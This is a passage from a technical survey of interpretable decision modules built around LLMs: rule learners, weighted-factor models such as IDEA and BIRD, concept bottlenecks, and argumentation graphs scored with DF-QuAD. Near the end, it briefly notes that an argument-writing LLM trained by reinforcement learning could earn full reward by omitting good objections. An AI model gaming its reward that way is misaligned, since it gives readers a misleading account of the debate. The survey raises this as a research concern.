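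This overlap results from the training method. TELLER converts the labels' outputs into probabilities with softmax, which compares them with one another, and training aims for a high probability for the correct label. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, show why this isn't enough for logical rules. If three labels have raw scores of −2, 1.5 and 3, softmax gives the third a probability of 81%, which is a good training result if that label is correct. But tanh turns the scores into −0.96, 0.91 and 0.995, so the second and third labels are both "true". During training, they add a layer that makes each label true only if all the others are false. They remove it afterwards, when the rules themselves exclude each other. TELLER's design doesn't include such a layer.

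Liu and colleagues published rules for two other collections, and the overlap is much larger in one of them. The table shows all three rule sets, simplified. Its last column counts the possible combinations of yes/no answers for which exactly one label holds, treating "every claim is true" as a single answer.

| Collection | "True" holds if | "False" holds if | Exactly one label holds |
|---|---|---|---|
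| GossipCop (entertainment) | the message is true, or is not false, or has inadequate background, or has no improper intention | the background is not accurate and objective | 16 of 32 |
| Constraint (COVID-19) | the background is accurate and objective, and the message is not false | the message is not true, or the background is not accurate and objective | 6 of 8 |
| PolitiFact (politics) | at least one of these fails: every claim is true, background adequate, content left out to distort the meaning, improper intention, message false | at least one of these fails: every claim is true, message true, background adequate, background accurate and objective | 10 of 128 |

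For political news, both labels hold for 117 of the 128 combinations. Some combinations are rare, since an LLM will seldom judge a message both true and false, so these counts don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But even an ordinary story with true claims and honest intentions satisfies both PolitiFact rules if its background is inadequate. The COVID-19 rules are the easiest to use. They conflict only when the background is accurate and the LLM judges the message neither true nor false, and they give no verdict only when the LLM judges the message both true and false.

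### Rule learners that use the meaning of the questions

The DNF layer receives only numbers, not the meaning of the questions, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. That is why a learned rule could count inadequate background as evidence that a story is true. A person writing the rule would have caught the mistake, and a language model might have too.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write the rules. Their system, CLIPPER, shows a coding LLM up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule, an "and" of conditions written as a short program. It tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight. The next sample concentrates on examples that the rules so far have failed to explain. The weight is

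α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where p is the weighted share of examples that the rule correctly matches, q is the share that it matches wrongly, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A rule with p = 0.30 and q = 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.55. To classify a case, the system adds the weights of all matching rules to a default score, which is usually negative, and answers yes if the total is above zero. With a default of −0.8, one such rule isn't enough and two are.

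CLIPPER's rule sets had a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the set-up. The weights are written with the rules, so a person can read exactly what the system computes, though they have to do some addition. Kumar and colleagues compared the LLM with SLIPPER, a method from 1999 that finds rules by statistical search and weights them in the same way. When both used samples of 100 examples per round, the LLM's rules had fewer errors at all nine training sizes, for instance 22.5% against 23.4% with 1,200 training examples. The advantage is small, and Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the LLM's background knowledge, which a DNF layer lacks. Errors rose when they replaced the names of columns and values with arbitrary labels.

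CLIPPER uses no LLM when it classifies a case. Its rules read table columns or search the text for patterns, so they can't use questions that need a model to answer, such as whether background information is objective. The same is true of the system in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o first lists reasons why a text might belong to a category, such as a film review being positive because of the plot, and writes example texts for each reason. A Tsetlin machine, which learns "and" clauses over the presence of words, then picks out the words typical of these texts. In the final classifier, clauses vote for or against each category. One clause learned from the examples for election news was "parliament" ∧ "election". Gao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to BERT's. Anyone can check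 whether a clause's words appear in a text, but the clause misses articles that express the same idea in other words.

### Other rules over concepts

Some recent systems are closer to TELLER and learn logic over concepts that a neural network extracts. *From Semantics to Symbols*, a 2025 workshop paper, introduces CogN-Syn, which first trains an encoder to translate text into a fixed vocabulary of concepts, then separately learns a small set of logical rules over them. Training the stages separately removes one source of leakage. *LogicCBMs* (2025) similarly trains a model to learn logical relations between concepts for images. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), a language model proposes DNF rules for images and scores how plausible each one is, so the rules depend partly on the model's plausibility scores.

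A system can learn readable rules without basing its decisions on them alone. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) learns fuzzy-logic rules over concepts such as a restaurant's food and service, some of which ChatGPT labelled. But its final classifier also receives the network's internal representation of the text, because Yang expected the rules alone to perform badly. The system therefore doesn't meet the definition of a decision module. Fuzzy logic can also disagree with ordinary true-or-false logic. If "and" means multiplication, two conditions that are each true to degree 0.7 give 0.49, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the clause is false although both conditions are true.

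Other designs keep the LLM's yes/no answers but learn a weight for each one and add the weights up instead of using "or". In *RLIE* (2025), an LLM judges whether a case satisfies each of a set of rules written in ordinary language. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), an LLM marks which features from a list are present in a text, and the system improves the list over several rounds. In both systems, several minor considerations can together outweigh a major one, which the "and" in TELLER prevents.

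## Deciding by weighted factors and probabilities

A bank may lend to an applicant with little collateral if their job is secure and their debts are low. A weighted sum of factors allows for this, and it can produce a probability as well as a verdict.

In IDEA, He and colleagues split the calculation into two parts:

P(O | Q) = Σ P(O | **f**) · P(**f** | Q)

The answering model estimates P(**f** | Q), and the decision module supplies P(O | **f**) for every factor setting **f**. Seven yes/no factors have 2⁷ = 128 settings, and few people would study a table of 128 probabilities. IDEA replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer weights than the table has entries.

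TELLER's rules came from news stories with known labels. IDEA's weights come from the LLM's judgements of hypothetical applicants, without any records of real loans. The LLM therefore affects the verdict twice, first when its judgements determine the weights and again when it reads the application. If it overrates stable employment, the weight for that factor will be too high, but a credit analyst can see the number and question it.

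### Fitting weights to the LLM's judgements

He and colleagues first query the LLM about different factor settings, such as a stable job, high debts and good collateral. For each setting, the LLM rates how likely approval is, using one of the seven verbal probabilities. With up to eight factors, the system covers every setting, which takes at most 256 queries. With more factors, it uses 256 settings chosen at random.

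The system then fits a logistic regression, a weighted sum that a curve converts into a probability:

P(O | **f**) = σ(α + Σ β_j f_j + Σ γ_ij f_i f_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each f_j is 1 if factor j is positive and 0 otherwise. The intercept α is the score when every factor is 0, and β_j is the weight of factor j. The interaction γ_ij is added only when factors i and j are both positive. The sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), so adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds of approval by e ≈ 2.7.

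In He and colleagues' credit model, stable employment has a weight of 1.82, which multiplies the odds by about 6.2. If the applicant also has an acceptable debt ratio, the interaction between the two factors adds 0.62, so stable employment multiplies the odds by e^(1.82 + 0.62) ≈ 11.5, if no other interaction applies.

Eight factors have 28 possible pairs, too many to study easily. Training therefore penalises interactions between factors and sets weak interactions to exactly zero. On a set of common-sense questions, the standard penalty removed 45.8% of the interactions. A penalty ten times stronger removed 87.5% but lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.6%.

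Fitting the formula requires numbers, but the LLM's replies are words. The right number for "likely" would be easier to find if the weights were known, and the weights would be easier to find if the numbers were known. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such circular problems, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a number for each word, such as 85% for "likely", and fit initial weights.
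2. For each probed setting, find the midpoint between the formula's prediction and the word's number, measured in log-odds. If the formula gives 70% and the LLM said "likely", the midpoint is about 78%.
3. Refit the weights to these midpoints.
4. Change each word's number to the average midpoint of the settings that received that word, within limits that keep the words in order.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 until the results stop changing, usually after 15 to 30 rounds.

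This makes the words and the weights agree with each other, but they can still be wrong about real applicants. They would agree perfectly if every word meant 50% and every weight were zero. Limits on what each word can mean prevent this, as does a penalty when the prediction and the LLM's word fall on opposite sides of 50%. The final probabilities therefore depend partly on the limits and starting values that the designers chose.

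### From a case to a probability

For example, suppose a model has an intercept of −1, a weight of 2 for stable employment, a weight of 1 for good collateral, and no interaction.

| Stable employment | Good collateral | Sum | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | 27% |
| no | yes | 0 | 50% |
| yes | no | 1 | 73% |
| yes | yes | 2 | 88% |

If the application answers both questions, IDEA looks up the verdict in the table. If it mentions a stable job but omits collateral, IDEA averages over the LLM's 50 completions of the case. If 30 of them include good collateral, the probability is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 73% ≈ 82%.

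These completions account for most of the computation for each case. With six factors, IDEA needs about 84 queries to build the module, then 6 to read each case and 50 to complete it. On Qwen-3-8B, each case took 18.4 seconds when the queries ran one after another, compared with 0.8 seconds for direct prompting. He and colleagues estimate about 5 seconds if the queries run in parallel.

### Average marginal effects

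A weight doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. In the small model, stable employment adds 46 percentage points for an applicant without collateral (27% to 73%) but 38 points for an applicant with it (50% to 88%). He and colleagues summarise a factor's influence by its average marginal effect (AME), the change in probability when the factor switches from 0 to 1, averaged over all settings of the other factors:

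AME_k = (1 / 2^(N−1)) Σ [P(O | f_k = 1, others) − P(O | f_k = 0, others)]

The average effect of stable employment is (0.462 + 0.381) / 2 ≈ 0.42, or 42 percentage points. For collateral it is (0.231 + 0.150) / 2 ≈ 0.19. Employment has exactly twice the weight of collateral, but its average effect is about 2.2 times as large.

The average counts every setting equally, however rare it is. If 90% of real applicants had good collateral, the effect of employment averaged over those applicants would be about 0.39. The difference is small here, but it could be large in a model with strong interactions.

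In the credit model, He and colleagues report average marginal effects (AMEs) of 0.284 for stable employment, 0.261 for an acceptable debt ratio, 0.223 for a good credit history and 0.139 for sufficient collateral. These are easier to explain to a loan officer than log-odds. However, each is almost exactly 0.156 times the factor's weight. The AME formula wouldn't normally give such a constant ratio, especially when two of the factors interact, so these figures are probably approximations based on the weights alone.

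### What a weighted sum misses

A weighted sum without interactions is easy to read because each factor always changes the score in the same direction and by the same amount. For the same reason, it can't represent a factor whose effect depends on another factor.

For example, suppose the answering model gets two questions about the singer's tour: "Does the message say the tour is cancelled?" and "Does the venue say the tour is cancelled?" The message is true if the answers match, so a weighted sum would have to be positive for yes/yes and no/no, and negative for yes/no and no/yes. With yes as 1, no as 0, an intercept α and weights β₁ and β₂, the scores for yes/yes and no/no add up to 2α + β₁ + β₂, and so do the scores for yes/no and no/yes. This total can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of intercept and weights gives the right decision in all four cases.

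Adding one interaction solves the problem. With an intercept of 1, two weights of −2 and an interaction of 4, matching answers score 1 and conflicting answers score −1. But the AME of each question is now zero, because changing one answer lowers the probability by 46 points when the other answer is no and raises it by 46 points when the other is yes. Someone who kept only the factors with large average effects would delete both questions, even though changing either answer always reverses the verdict.

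Interactions seem to matter in practice too. When He and colleagues removed them from IDEA with Qwen-3-32B, average accuracy on five datasets fell from 78.6% to 71.0%. Much of this drop came from the stock movement dataset, where accuracy fell from 69.3% to 51.7%. But accuracy there also fell to 51.6% when they kept the interactions and used fixed numbers for the verbal probabilities, so that drop may be weak evidence about interactions in particular. On the other four datasets, removing interactions lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.3 points.

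It is less clear whether pairs are enough. He and colleagues traced 42.8% of the larger model's sampled errors to the decision module, and they suggest that it can't represent complex dependencies among several factors. A small neural network could, but using one as the decision module with Qwen-3-8B raised average accuracy on three datasets only from 66.7% to 67.4%, which was not statistically significant. A more flexible formula may help more with the larger model, but they didn't test that.

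### Fixed words and independent factors

BIRD, the forerunner of IDEA, uses the same equation with a simpler decision module. Feng and colleagues give each value of each factor its own probability p_j, meaning the probability of the outcome if that value were the only thing known. They combine these probabilities with a formula published in 1982 for pooling expert opinions, which they simplify by giving every factor equal weight and assuming that both outcomes start at 50%:

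P(O | **f**) = Π p_j / (Π p_j + Π (1 − p_j))

If three factor values have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the product of the probabilities is 0.224, the product of their complements is 0.036, and the result is 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.036) ≈ 0.86. In log-odds, the formula adds up the factors' contributions (1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 ≈ 1.83), as a logistic regression does. BIRD's module is therefore a weighted sum without interactions.

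Each p_j starts at 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on whether the LLM classifies the factor value as supporting the outcome, neutral or opposing it. Feng and colleagues then prompt the LLM for verbal probabilities for 128 random settings, convert these to numbers with a fixed scale, and adjust each p_j to match. They add a penalty to discourage adjustments that would turn a supporting value into an opposing one.

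With Llama 3.1 (70B), this fitting raised accuracy on three datasets by 5.6 to 8.8 points compared with leaving every p_j at its starting value. With Llama 2 (70B), the gain was only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

BIRD treats factors as independent in two ways. Its pooling formula assumes that they don't interact, and when a case leaves a factor open, BIRD treats all of that factor's values as equally likely. Suppose an applicant in the small model has a high income and good collateral, but the application doesn't mention their job. BIRD's method would give stable employment a 50% chance, which makes the approval probability 69%. If the high income led the LLM to include a stable job in 40 of IDEA's 50 completions, IDEA would give 80%.

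IDEA's answer is better than BIRD's if the LLM's assumptions about typical applicants are accurate, but worse if they are stereotypes. BIRD's assumption of equal chances is a cruder guess, but it is obviously a guess and requires no extra queries.

BIRD can also use its probabilities to choose a follow-up question, by finding the most important factor that the case doesn't mention. Feng and colleagues had crowd-workers compare these questions with ones the LLM wrote directly, across 250 common-sense cases. The workers preferred BIRD's question in 52.8% of cases and the LLM's in 32.8%, and rated the rest equal.

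### Choosing between several actions

A farmer deciding what to plant has more options than a lender approving or rejecting a loan, and the best one depends on unknowns such as next year's weather. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) bases such choices on expected utility, which is the average of how good an action's possible results are, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the probability of a drought is 30%. Apples have a utility of 2 in a normal year and −1 in a drought, while pears have 1.5 and 0.8. The expected utilities are 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1 for apples and 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.29 for pears. Pears are the better choice, although apples have the higher utility in a normal year, which is more likely.

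DeLLMa obtains the probabilities and utilities as follows:

1. The LLM lists the unknown factors and a few possible values for each.
2. It gives each value a verbal probability. A fixed table converts these words into numbers, which the system rescales so that each factor's probabilities add up to 1.
3. The system draws combinations of values at random, treating the factors as independent, and pairs each combination with every action.
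4. The LLM ranks these pairs in batches, for example by judging whether pears in a drought are preferable to apples in a normal year.
5. A statistical model converts the rankings into utilities. The system averages them for each action and chooses the highest.

He and colleagues describe DeLLMa as relying on the LLM for precise numerical utilities, but the LLM only ranks outcomes. The numbers come from a Bradley–Terry model, which finds a utility u for each outcome such that

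P(outcome i ranks above outcome j) = e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j))

If outcome i's utility is 1 higher than outcome j's, i should rank above j about 73% of the time. These utilities measure how consistently the LLM prefers one outcome to another, which may differ from how much better that outcome is. For example, a farmer would always prefer a slightly larger profit, even if the difference hardly mattered. Averaging these utilities across good and bad years can therefore give too much weight to small but obvious differences.

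DeLLMa's rankings agreed fairly well with people's. Its preference matched that of Liu, Fu and colleagues in 65.3% to 70.4% of comparisons, depending on the LLM, while they agreed with one another 77.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, accuracy seems to have depended mostly on the rankings rather than the probabilities. In the crop-planting test, making every value equally likely lowered accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3% with GPT-4 and from 47.5% to 45.8% with Gemini 1.5. The drop was larger with Claude 3, from 40.8% to 32.5%.

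DeLLMa's formula is set before a case arrives, but its utilities are new for each decision. A person can inspect them afterwards, but can't approve them in advance the way a bank can approve IDEA's weights.

### Weights learned from labelled cases

Concept bottleneck models for text learn their weights from labelled cases. This ties the weights to real outcomes but requires enough labelled cases.

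*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models. For each concept, GPT-4 answers a question about the text, such as how a restaurant review describes the variety of the menu. A positive answer scores +1, a negative answer scores −1, and "uncertain" or "not applicable" scores 0. Linear regression then predicts ratings from these scores, and logistic regression predicts categories. GPT-4 also quotes the passage that supports each answer, so a reader can check the answer.

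The system finds its own concepts from its prediction errors. Suppose it scores reviews only on "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains about a limited menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. The system gives GPT-4 groups of texts like these, with similar scores but large prediction errors, and prompts it for a concept that separates them, such as "menu variety". The system keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts by more than a set amount. The search runs for 30 rounds. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises this search as expensive and instead extracts all the features from clinical notes in one step.

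On three sentiment datasets, Text Bottleneck Models averaged 89.6% accuracy, close to the 90.0% of a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task. On fake news, they reached 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for the GPT-3.5 model. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the weighted sum causes this gap because it adds each concept's contribution separately, while whether a claim is factual can depend on when someone made it.

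Their data suggest another possible reason. For the median concept, GPT-4's answers matched people's 89.3% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 54.9% on fake news. For example, GPT-4 asserted that a text could be fact-checked when it had no outside sources to check the text against. Better questions might therefore help as much as interactions would, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

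For DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries with 560,000 training texts, asking an LLM about 476 concepts in every text would require about 267 million queries. The system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, called CB-LLM, avoids this:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures how similar each text is to each concept.
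3. A smaller language model learns to predict these similarity scores.
4. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero or close to it.

The resulting system is fast because it classifies new texts without querying an LLM. In an earlier paper on the system, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the penalty lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of four datasets.

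However, the scores are similarities rather than answers to questions, and CB-LLM changes them before training. It sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept under a label other than the text's correct one. A positive review that complains about prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced", and the model trains on that score. On Yelp reviews, this correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, but some of the gain may be leakage, since the score for "overpriced" now also depends on whether the review is negative.

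CB-LLM also requires training a language model, which is difficult with only a few labelled texts. For such cases, *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes predicting labels solely from the similarity between texts and concepts.

BC-LLM, which Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, returns to questions that an LLM answers, usually with yes or no. It uses only a few concepts at a time and searches for better ones. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Here the LLM's general knowledge of which concepts are plausible serves as the prior, and the data correct it. Each step of the search replaces one concept:

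1. Remove a concept and split the training cases into two random parts.
2. Show the LLM the phrases that best predict the outcome in one part, and ask for replacement concepts.
3. Have the LLM answer the new questions for every case.
4. Use the other part to decide whether to accept a replacement.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

min(1, p(held-out outcomes | new concepts) / p(held-out outcomes | old concepts))

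where both probabilities come from logistic regressions that also use the outcomes in the first part. The search always accepts a concept that predicts the held-out outcomes better. If a concept makes those outcomes a quarter as probable, the search accepts it 25% of the time, which helps it avoid getting stuck with the first reasonable set.

Splitting the data lets the LLM see some cases while keeping others unseen to test its suggestions. Without seeing any data, it would suggest many irrelevant concepts. Feng, Kothari and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the search settles on the most predictive concepts as the amount of data grows, even if the LLM's prior is poor. However, the proof concerns the search's long-run behaviour, and their experiments used only five rounds.

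In one experiment, the researchers added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. Four clinicians rated how predictive the concepts were, from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those from the other methods and the main features of the hospital's model averaged 2.1 or less.

BC-LLM produces a collection of small models and averages their predictions. The share of models that include a concept shows how certain the choice of that concept is. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the readmission models, and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. But using several models makes a verdict harder to read, because a person has to look at several lists of concepts and weights, some of which may contain slightly different versions of the same question.

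## Deciding by weighing arguments for and against

A credit analyst may count an applicant's secure job in favour of a loan, then learn that the employer is about to close. The news weakens a reason for the loan but may not itself be a reason against the loan. A weighted sum can represent this only with an extra term for the interaction between the two factors. In an argument graph, an argument can support or attack either the decision or another argument.

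The usual kind of graph is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It consists of arguments, each with a base score from 0 to 1, and links of support or attack between the arguments. A rule computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its supporters and attackers. Most systems arrange the arguments as a tree with the claim or decision at the root, so the calculation starts at the leaves and works towards the root.

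### The DF-QuAD rule

Most of these systems use a rule called DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"). *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) explains that DF-QuAD replaced an earlier rule, QuAD, whose results could jump abruptly.

The rule first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the arguments on one side:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

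A side with no arguments gets 0. Two supporting arguments with strengths 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each additional supporting argument closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so the total never exceeds 1.

The rule then compares the two sides. Let s be the combined support, a the combined attack and b the base score of the argument they point to:

- If s ≥ a, strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a)
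- If a > s, strength = b − b(a − s)

The base score moves toward 1 if the arguments for are stronger and toward 0 if the arguments against are stronger. The fraction of the remaining distance it moves equals the difference in strength between the two sides. If the two sides are equal, the base score doesn't change.

Suppose the decision to lend starts at 0.5 and has one supporter, a secure job, with a base score of 0.8. The decision's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The news about the employer attacks the supporter with a strength of 0.75, which reduces the supporter's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The decision's strength falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

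### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use DF-QuAD to check claims. Their system works in three steps:

1. The LLM writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It can reply "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument.
2. The same LLM gives each argument a base score, by stating from 0% to 100% how confident it is that the argument makes a compelling case.
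3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

In a deeper version, the LLM also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of the two arguments, making six in total. The claim needs a base score too, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the LLM's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, scores 0.85, and the attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, scores 0.70. With this difference of 0.15, a claim that started at 0.5 would rise only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, but the paper reports a final score of 0.75. If b is the claim's starting score, solving b + (1 − b) × 0.15 = 0.75 gives b ≈ 0.71. The LLM must therefore have rated the claim at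 about 0.71 before the arguments were weighed, and they added only 0.04.

With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, the verdict is "true" exactly when the supporter has the higher score, so it depends entirely on two percentages from the LLM. A lack of records is a weak reason to call the Kepler claim false, and 0.70 seems too high. DF-QuAD has no way to detect that, but the deeper version might. If the LLM objected that lists of banned books survive, and scored the objection at 0.6, the attacker's score would fall to 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the neutral claim's score would rise to 0.785.

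The scores also depend on how the prompt asks for them. Freedman and colleagues tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for scoring them. With one writing prompt and a neutral claim, average accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 63.4% depending on the scoring prompt.

As with DeLLMa, the formula is fixed in advance, but the LLM produces new arguments and scores for each case.

### Arguments from several models

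A single LLM may miss an important argument or overrate its own arguments. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects arguments from several models and uses a different model to score them. In the main experiments, three small open models each generate up to three arguments about the claim and label each one as supporting or attacking it. A deeper version repeats this step for each of those arguments. Each model's output forms a tree, and the system merges the trees into one. GPT-4o mini then rates every argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity using seven verbal labels, which a fixed table converts into numbers.

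In one example, about whether more Americans go to college, the system gave the claim a strength of 0.837 and correctly classified it as true. GPT-4o mini had rated two of the nine arguments at only 0.05. In DF-QuAD, an argument that weak closes only 5% of the remaining gap between its side's combined strength and 1, so a few bad arguments do little harm if the scorer gives them low scores.

Repeated arguments are a bigger problem. Suppose all three models share a misconception and offer the same supporting argument in different words, and the scorer gives each version 0.6. DF-QuAD combines them to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94, as if they were three separate reasons. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments whose similarity in meaning exceeded a threshold. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with keeping every argument. The difference is small, but it suggests that duplicates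 did little harm in these tests, possibly because models agree more often on good arguments than on bad ones, so counting repeats adds some useful information.

A much larger effect came from having GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments, which raised accuracy by about 13 points.

### Adding an "uncertain" verdict

A strength close to 0.5 may mean that the evidence conflicts, but an argumentative LLM must still answer "true" or "false". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, add a third verdict. A claim is judged false if its strength is 1/3 or less, true if it is 2/3 or more, and uncertain in between. Every claim starts at 0.5, so one side needs a lead of at least 1/3 for a verdict of true or false. The Kepler claim, at 0.575, would be judged uncertain.

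A claim stays at 0.5 if the arguments for and against it are equally strong, or if it has no arguments. TELLER's truth value of 0 has the same ambiguity, but with weighed arguments a reader can look at the graph to see which case applies. Freedman and colleagues focused their tests on conflicting evidence and removed the claims labelled "not enough evidence" from one of their two test collections.

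They also train the LLM, which the earlier system used as it was. The scorer is an LLM with a small network on top that outputs a number from 0 to 1. Its training has two stages:

1. The small network learns to reproduce the scores that the LLM gives when prompted.
2. The scorer rates the arguments for claims with known labels, and DF-QuAD computes each claim's strength. Training then reduces the squared difference between that strength and a target of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain or 0 for false.

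The second stage works because DF-QuAD is differentiable, meaning that calculus can determine how much a small change in any score would change the claim's strength. Training can therefore trace an error in the verdict back to individual scores, although nobody has labelled the arguments themselves. For a claim that starts at 0.5, a small increase in supporter i's score changes the claim's strength at the rate

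0.5 × Π (1 − v_j), over all other supporters j

With no other supporters, the rate is 0.5. Another supporter with a score of 0.9 reduces it to 0.05, so training hardly adjusts an argument's score when it has another strong supporter beside it.

A scorer trained this way might reach the right verdicts with strange scores. Freedman and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much scores varied across paraphrases of the same argument, and how well the scores matched an expected ranking of four arguments from strongest to weakest. Some scorers had also been trained to score paraphrases alike and to keep stronger arguments at least 0.1 above weaker ones.

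| Scorer | Variance across paraphrases (lower is better) | Agreement with expected ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted without training | 0.013 | 0.878 |
| Trained on verdicts, using Qwen3-8B's arguments | 0.007 | 0.525 |
| The same, with the extra goals | 0.005 | 0.944 |
| Trained on verdicts, using GPT-5's arguments | 0.008 | 0.709 |
| The same, with the extra goals | 0.006 | 0.921 |

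Training on verdicts alone made the scores steadier but ranked the arguments less accurately. The scorer that trained on verdicts with GPT-5's arguments still had the highest accuracy of any system on one of the two test collections. Its verdicts improved even though it judged individual arguments less well, which matters to anyone who reads the scores as an explanation. Adding the extra training goals corrected the rankings, as measured against the order of strength in which GPT-5 had written the arguments and which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had confirmed. Nobody has yet tested whether people would rank the arguments the same way.

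The LLM that writes the arguments is trained by reinforcement learning, which tries different outputs and makes those that get a higher reward more likely. For each claim, the LLM writes two sets of arguments, and a fixed scorer and DF-QuAD compute the claim's strength from each set. The reward is 100 if the strength falls in the correct range, and it drops steadily to −100 as the strength moves away from that range. Output that the system can't read as a list of arguments gets −1,000.

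This reward depends only on the claim's final strength. When a claim is true, the LLM can earn the full reward by leaving out good objections, which would make the graph a less faithful account of the debate. Freedman and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people prefer the arguments from before or after training. Training had only a small effect on accuracy, so there may be little reason to accept this risk.

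### Fixed topics for peer review

For some decisions, people know in advance which considerations should count. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) uses a paper's reviews to predict whether a conference or journal will accept it. In its three-layer graph, the sentences of a review support or attack seven aspects of the paper, such as clarity, novelty and soundness, and these aspects support or attack acceptance.

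An LLM determines which aspects each sentence is about, and a smaller model classifies the sentence as positive or negative. Suppose clarity starts at 0.5, and a review contains two positive sentences about it, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and a negative one with a strength of 0.9. The positive sentences combine into a support of 0.8, and the negative one gives an attack of 0.9, so DF-QuAD gives clarity a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

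An aspect supports acceptance if its strength s is 0.5 or more and attacks it otherwise. Its influence depends on its distance from the midpoint:

new score = 2 × |s − 0.5|

Clarity therefore attacks acceptance with a score of only 0.1. An aspect at 0 or 1 would have a score of 1.

In the best settings, a sentence's base score is the smaller model's confidence that the sentence is positive or negative. This measures tone rather than importance, so a politely worded sentence about a fatal flaw could score lower than an angry complaint about typos.

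Sukpanichnant and colleagues compare several ways of combining reviewers. One is to average each aspect's strength across the reviews and apply the rule again. If novelty has a strength of 0.9 in one review and 0.1 in another, the average is 0.5 and the new score is 0. Novelty then has no effect on the decision, even though the reviewers disagreed strongly about it.

The method that worked best overall computes a separate decision for each reviewer and converts it to a vote from −2 (strong reject) to 2 (strong accept). The paper is accepted if the votes add up to more than 0. For example, if the strengths for three reviewers are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, their votes are 0, 0 and 2, so the paper is accepted. A simple majority of accept or reject votes would reject the same paper.

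### Arguments prepared before the case

PeerArg fixes the topics in advance, but the arguments about them come from each new set of reviews. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present ArgEval, a system that prepares the arguments in advance too, so that a correction made in one case can carry over to others. Corrections to an argumentative LLM can't carry over, because it generates new arguments for each case. ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

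An LLM reads four clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments, which the researchers narrowed to nine. For each treatment, the LLM writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a base score and states when it applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. A program can check these conditions.

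When a patient's case arrives, the LLM only extracts facts such as age and tumour location. The program removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments attached to it, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment. Doctors can therefore review all the arguments and scores before the system is used on any patient.

Dejl and colleagues demonstrated a correction on one patient, for whom the system had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly:

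- For a high dose of radiotherapy, two arguments correctly warned that a lower dose usually suits elderly patients better, but four supporting arguments outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the attackers' base scores and lowered the supporters'.
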